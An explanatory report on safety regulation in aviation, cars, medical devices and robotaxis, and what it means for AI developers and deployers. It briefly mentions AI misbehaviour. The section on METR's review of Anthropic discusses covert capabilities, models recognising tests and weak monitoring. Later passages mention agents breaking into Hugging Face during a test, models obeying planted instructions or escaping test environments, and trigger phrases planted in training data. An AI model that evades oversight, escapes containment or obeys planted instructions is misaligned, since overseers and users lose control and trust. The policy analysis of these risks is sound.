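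Researchers have also studied the effects of *safety management systems*, in which an organisation assigns responsibility for safety, looks for hazards and checks whether its remedies work. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2012 paper *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* found 37 relevant studies, only 14 of which concerned rare, catastrophic accidents. Several studies found lower accident rates in organisations with certified systems, but their results differed on which parts of the system mattered. The bureau has since begun a study of common deficiencies in airlines' systems, after several investigations found serious problems with them.

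### What the Commercial Aviation Safety Team claims

The strongest claim that a particular programme reduced harm concerns the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the US government and the airline industry formed in 1997. American airlines had just had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, which killed 841 people. CAST aimed to cut the risk of death by 80% in ten years.

Its teams took accident reports, listed everything that had gone wrong, and proposed ways to prevent each problem. The team studying crashes into terrain made 106 proposals. A second team judged which were practical and affordable, and reduced the list to eight projects.

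The FAA reports that the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". That figure describes what happened to airline safety as a whole. The figure for CAST's own contribution is 73%, and it comes from a model. For each past accident, analysts estimated how likely each project was to have prevented it, and how widely airlines had adopted the project. If terrain warnings would have prevented a certain crash nine times out of ten, and 95% of the fleet has them, the model removes

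0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

of that crash from the total. The analysts who made these estimates worked for CAST, and the account of them in Flight Safety Foundation (2007) is by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in the programme.

The case that CAST's projects were worth their cost is stronger. Matthews estimates that they cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year by preventing accidents. Even a tenth of the savings the model predicts would come to about $870 million over the 13 years. CAST (2016) later raised its estimate of the savings to $852 million a year.

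Collecting safety data reduces harm only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found from existing records that airliners and helicopters had come too close to each other near the airport 15,214 times since October 2021.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX went through this entire regime, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added a function, MCAS, that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

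Boeing had to grade the severity of an unintended MCAS activation. For normal flight, it chose "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore did not apply, and Boeing let MCAS act on the reading of one sensor.

The grade depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the failed sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

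In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but kept its old hazard classification. The US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the changes. The FAA's test pilots knew about the changes, but key engineers responsible for certification did not.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA then estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the Lion Air crash.

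Even with the two crashes, 2018–2022 is the safest period in Barnett's table. But the crashes show how far a regulator's checks can depend on the maker's own analysis. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. An official reviewing such an analysis can check the arithmetic, but finding out whether pilots really react in four seconds requires putting ordinary pilots in a simulator with a realistic fault.

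In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and restricted what the FAA may delegate. The hospital assistant's equivalent of the four seconds is the claim that clinicians catch at least half of the wrong drafts. Someone other than the supplier should also test that claim.

### Cars, medical devices and cyberattacks

For cars, the best evidence concerns physical protection. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that safety technologies such as seat belts, airbags and stability control had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for ISO 26262, the standard for faults in electronics and software. Its effect would be hard to detect, because NHTSA's investigators traced only about 2% of crashes to a fault in the vehicle, and most of those involved tyres or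 brakes.

For medical devices, even the number of injuries is uncertain. Hospitals have historically reported very few of the device problems they had, so a rise in reports may mean more harm or just more reporting.

Cybersecurity rules are even harder to assess, because there was hardly any harm for them to reduce. Agencies knew of no injuries from the weaknesses in the pacemakers, insulin pumps and patient monitors described earlier, and GAO knew of no successful attack on an aircraft's flight electronics. Suppose that, without rules, hackers would injure someone through a car once every ten years on average. Even if the rules had no effect, the chance of five years without an injury would be about 61% (*e*⁻⁰·⁵). The rules have got some weaknesses fixed, such as the open ports on Bombardier jets, but nobody knows whether anyone would have exploited those weaknesses.

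Some attacks fall outside the rules. IATA reports that jamming of satellite navigation rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and that *spoofing*, in which a false signal gives aircraft the wrong position, rose by 193%. The industry's definition of a cyberattack excludes jamming. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. No medical device rule would have applied to the supplier's office computers.

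### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI devices that the FDA already regulates provide more direct evidence. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

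That figure counts recalls, and a few devices were recalled many times. Only 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year. The US health department also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical testing as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that testing before release catches faults, although companies that test their products may also be more careful in other ways. A second study gives weaker support. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 AI devices and found 43 recalls, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Devices without information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of the others, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

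A recall can mean that the regime worked, because someone found and dealt with a fault, or that it failed, because the fault reached patients. Neither study measured injuries, so neither can show which is true. A low recall rate could also mean that nobody was looking for faults. Lee and colleagues note that they could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

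Robotaxis have the best safety evidence of any AI product, because police and insurers already count crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. Waymo's own researchers wrote the most detailed peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that comparison. The most independent study is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute. Waymo's *Safety Impact* website has the latest figures.

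| Who did the comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 87–99% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims | Statistically significant |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to police | Roughly 59–75% |
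| Waymo website | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Roughly 85–99% |

The two rough intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes, 64 in the third row and about three in the fourth. They allow for chance but not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

Those errors could be large. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, whereas Waymo had to report even minor scrapes until the federal reporting order changed in 2025. IIHS had to judge whether a person would have reported each of 736 Waymo crashes, and kept only 22% of them. Its results also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. But overall it found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% on Waymo's website. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with drivers of the latest cars, which have modern driver assistance,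 and still found 90% fewer injury claims.

It is too early to compare deaths, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce only about three. Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as driving past stopped school buses. The results apply only to Waymo. Other companies, including Cruise, which lost its permits, do not publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their rates.

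These studies are better evidence that Waymo's technology reduces harm than that regulation does, since no federal regulator had to approve the cars' driving before release. But the federal reporting order let outsiders check the company's claims.

### Cost and delay

Compliance can be cheap or very expensive. The FAA spends about $13,500 on each cybersecurity special condition, though manufacturers' own costs are unknown. In a 2010 survey, about 200 American device companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device to market, including $24 million on work related to FDA requirements. They also said that American patients got new devices about two years later than patients elsewhere. These figures are probably too high, because industry groups backed the survey and most of the invited companies did not respond.

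Failures cost money too. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Delaying a new product can also lead to injuries if it is safer than what it replaces. By Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would have had 841 more injury crashes. A regulator that kept the cars off the road until it had conclusive proof of their safety would have prevented the school-bus violations, but many of those additional crashes would have happened.

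### What follows for other AI systems

Robotaxis show that an AI system can do a dangerous job more safely than people. The same comparison is much harder for a language model, because it requires a count of injuries, a measure of use and a record of how often people get the same task wrong. The hospital knows how many renewals it handles, but may not know how many injuries result or how often people make mistakes with renewals.

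Even with all three, getting an answer would take time. Suppose clinicians working alone let through ten wrong prescriptions a year in 100,000 renewals, and the hospital counts only five in the assistant's first year. If nothing had improved, there would still be about a 7% chance of a count that low. A second year with five more would reduce the chance to about 1%, provided staff notice every error and the model stays the same. In practice, the developer would probably update the model in that time, so the hospital would be measuring a mixture of versions. It would need quicker measures, such as the share of planted errors that clinicians catch.

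## Whether AI developers should carry the same duties

No law requires the hospital to test its clinicians with planted errors. The European Union has set duties for AI suppliers that resemble those of medical device makers, but most do not apply yet, and the United States relies largely on voluntary commitments. People disagree about whether governments should go further, and about whether the main duties belong to the developer that trains a model or the deployer that uses it.

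### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and their suppliers have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Others are part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, as most medical devices do, and their suppliers have until 2 August 2028. If the hospital assistant counts as a medical device, its supplier must follow the medical device rules now but has until August 2028 to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties.

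The supplier will then need a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The supplier must look for risks in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system against thresholds set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. As in other industries, it must consider design changes first and information for users last. It also needs a plan for collecting data on how the system performs after sale and a *quality management system*, a set of documented procedures for matters such as design, testing and data handling.

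A deployer such as the hospital must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The Act also requires suppliers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a hospital could comply without measuring how many wrong drafts its clinicians miss.

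Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give companies that build products on a model documentation of what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning harm on a very large scale. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it examine at least four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model. As Touzet and colleagues note, the code also calls for risk modelling, which traces how a hazard could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.

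In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

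Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that after a White House meeting in the autumn, AI executives committed to regulating themselves through internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules. President Trump strongly opposes regulating AI and calls criticism that AI is dangerous a "hoax".

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the frameworks themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, including that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally, and that it dropped from its policy a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both decisions as necessary for flexibility,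 but UN Regulation 155 doesn't let carmakers give themselves that flexibility.

### Round the cycle with a carmaker

The table compares a carmaker's duties in Europe with those in the AI Act and the code of practice.

| Step | Carmaker | Supplier of high-risk AI (from 2027 or 2028) | Developer of the most capable models (now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Describes the vehicle and the operating limits of any automated driving | States the intended purpose | Lists intended tasks and forbidden uses |
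| Find hazards | Analyses faults, performance limits and attacks | Analyses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Analyses large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons |
| Show evidence before release | Obtains an authority's approval | Checks its own work or uses an independent body, depending on the product | Reports to the AI Office but needs no approval |
| Monitor | Watches for defects and cyberattacks | Collects data from deployers and other sources | Keeps assessing the model and reports serious incidents |
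| Correct | Recalls cars; seeks new approval for some updates | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | Must restrict or withdraw a model if the European Commission demands it |

The most obvious difference is at release. Some countries require carmakers to get approval before selling a car, but developers of general-purpose models don't need approval. American carmakers don't need it either, but they must meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if it shows that a vehicle has a safety defect. Export controls gave the US government something like a recall power over Anthropic's models, but those laws govern foreign access to technology and do not define an unsafe model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet.

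The first step may matter more. A carmaker knows that people will drive the car on roads, and it relies on this when it rates exposure and controllability. The developer of a general-purpose model can list "drafting documents" as an intended task without knowing that a hospital will use the model for prescriptions.

### METR's review of Anthropic

No authority approves AI models, so the nearest thing to an outside safety assessment is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer does not want. Three of the eight main claims supporting this argument are that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (broadly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very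 unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about.

The structure resembles the hospital's safety case, but many of the claims use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" where the hospital would give a number. Anthropic also admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic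 left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a developer judges a model safe because its capabilities are limited, that judgment holds only until the developer trains a stronger model. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and one other model, and Anthropic has since introduced Mythos 5.2. The misalignment risk was already rising. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company had rated it "very low" in its previous report.

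The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. An aviation authority can demand further tests and refuse approval, but METR had no power to do either.

METR now has much better access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". METR used extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of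 the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The extra access gave METR firmer grounds for its conclusions, but readers still have to take much of the evidence on trust.

Outside review can improve a safety argument even when the review is not legally binding. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

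*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs standard claims to check and settled methods for checking them, and that neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. A law could make evaluators independent and give them a right of entry, but it could not supply those methods.

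### Layers of protection for the most capable models

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he oversaw the writing of safety reports on 12 model launches and led the drafting of the company's main safety policy. After leaving, he argued in The Atlantic that leading AI companies should operate like the aviation or nuclear industry, with redundant safeguards that keep inevitable human errors from causing disasters. He called for "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026) and wrote that OpenAI instead "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

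The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument, because OpenAI's hacking test depended heavily on a single layer, the isolated environment. But more layers help only if they fail independently, and two similar language models might fail together.

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including aviation, nuclear power and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with *deterministic* requirements, which rule out particular events under stated conditions. Aviation, for example, has a probabilistic limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours and a deterministic rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The team thinks AI developers need both kinds of requirement, but considers today's models too opaque for strong guarantees and wants more research into AI that engineers can prove is safe.

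In one arrangement the team suggests, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. Policymakers would have to choose those limits. Cotra's problem would also affect the audit, because experts who disagree about how to measure a risk can't say whether it is below a limit.

Akhil Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 article for Live Science, thinks AI companies should act before governments do, though he considers government rules essential too. He describes the companies as hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. He recommends the nuclear industry as a model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades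 their plants and shares lessons among operators.

That institute had two advantages that an AI version would lack. A government regulator that could shut down reactors backed it, and most operators served separate territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, which discourages sharing, as Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence shows.

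### Duties on each use

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their example is phishing, where a fraudulent email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may look like any other email, so a developer can't train a model to refuse to write it without also blocking honest requests, but an email provider can check the link. On this view, most duties belong with whoever puts AI to a particular use, under the regulator that already oversees that field.

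Sector regulation works well for much of the hospital assistant. A health regulator is better placed than an AI office to judge whether five wrong prescriptions a year are acceptable. But sector rules have gaps. For example, American law exempts some software that makes recommendations to clinicians from medical device regulation, provided the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The assistant might qualify for this exemption because its clinicians can check every draft, even if they no longer do.

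A bigger gap is harm that occurs before anyone deploys a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so a sector regulator had no deployer to supervise.

Placing most duties on the developer instead would require it to analyse hazards in uses it does not know about. As Khlaaf argues, it can't do this for every conceivable task, and it can't see hazards like the clinician's long queue. But other hazards vary much less between uses, so the developer can test for them, for example by checking how readily a model follows planted instructions, whether it helps people build weapons, and whether it tries to escape from a test environment.

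The hospital has the reverse problem, because it must analyse a model that it cannot inspect. It can still test and limit the assistant as a whole, but it probably could not find a trigger phrase planted in the training data.

### How parts suppliers divide the same problem

Aircraft and car makers have long bought parts from suppliers that do not know exactly where each part will end up. For example, an engine manufacturer obtains its own approval for an engine that several aircraft makers may use. US rules require the manufacturer to state in the installation instructions what its safety analysis assumes about things outside its control, such as warning devices and maintenance checks. The aircraft maker must then ensure that those assumptions hold for its design.

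ISO 26262 allows something similar for cars, called a *safety element out of context*. A chip maker might develop a processor on the assumptions that it will be used at level D and that a separate circuit will restart it if it freezes. A carmaker that wants to use the chip in a brake computer checks whether the computer has such a circuit. If it doesn't, the carmaker adds one or redoes the analysis. When the two companies develop a part together, a contract called a *development interface agreement* sets out who does each analysis and what evidence they exchange.

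The developer of the hospital assistant's model could provide a similar list. The entries here are invented.

| What the developer states | What the hospital or its software supplier does |
|---|---|
| Tests covered messages in English and Spanish | Sends messages in other languages to staff |
| The model sometimes follows instructions planted in a message | Uses a separate program to block changes of dose |
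| Nobody has tested doses for children | Rejects requests for patients under 18 |
| This version stays available for a year, with 90 days' notice of its retirement | Confirms that it can test a replacement within 90 days |

The developer doesn't need to know about prescription renewals to write the left column, and the hospital can act on it without seeing inside the model. The hospital also learns from the third row about a danger it might otherwise have missed.

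EU law partly provides for this. Once the high-risk duties apply, a supplier must have a written agreement with the companies that provide its components, covering the information and technical access it needs. Anyone who adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use also takes on the supplier's duties. A hospital that turned an ordinary chatbot into a prescription assistant could therefore legally become the supplier, with far more duties than a hospital that bought a finished product.

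The comparison with parts is weaker in some respects. A chip maker can test its chip across the full range of temperatures and voltages it allows, but no developer can test every message a patient might write. A carmaker that orders millions of chips can demand the evidence, whereas one hospital usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. Hospitals could negotiate as a group, or regulators could specify what the list must contain. Neither would help much with published weights, because the developer may have no contract with the people who download them.

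### Small firms and low-stakes uses

Some opponents think heavy duties would entrench the largest AI companies. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large firms were stoking fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open-source models. He added that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for damaging laws.

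The economic part of this argument is plausible. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $10 million. European privacy law provides some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% in the week after the EU's data protection rules took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%.

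Lawmakers can limit this effect with thresholds. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a threshold suits dangers that only the most capable models pose, but it would make no sense for prescription software, because a small company's product can injure a patient as badly as a large company's.

Large firms can also influence the rules in their own favour. Mowshowitz reports that one of Calvin's complaints concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Calvin thinks the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled this better. A law that entrenches large firms may therefore be too weak rather than too strict.

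For many uses of AI, the full set of duties would not be worth the effort, whatever the firm's size. Suppose hazard analysis, testing and monitoring take 500 hours a year for any system and halve its errors. A hospital that would otherwise let through ten wrong prescriptions a year spends 100 hours on each one it prevents, which is reasonable if some of them could kill. A bookshop whose assistant would otherwise make 1,000 bad recommendations a year spends only one hour on each one it prevents, but even that is not worth it when the customer could have ignored the recommendation or returned the book.

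The AI Act imposes no requirements on most such systems apart from rules such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, though ordinary consumer law still applies. The same reasoning covers software that suggests film titles, sorts holiday photographs or drafts advertisements for a person to edit.

However, a system's subject doesn't reliably show how much harm it could do. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner suggested a drink that would have produced chlorine gas, after users entered cleaning products as ingredients. A program that accepted only foods from a fixed list would have prevented this, without the need for a safety case. The bookshop would also need to reassess the risks if it let its assistant read customers' emails and issue refunds, because a planted instruction could then cost somebody money.
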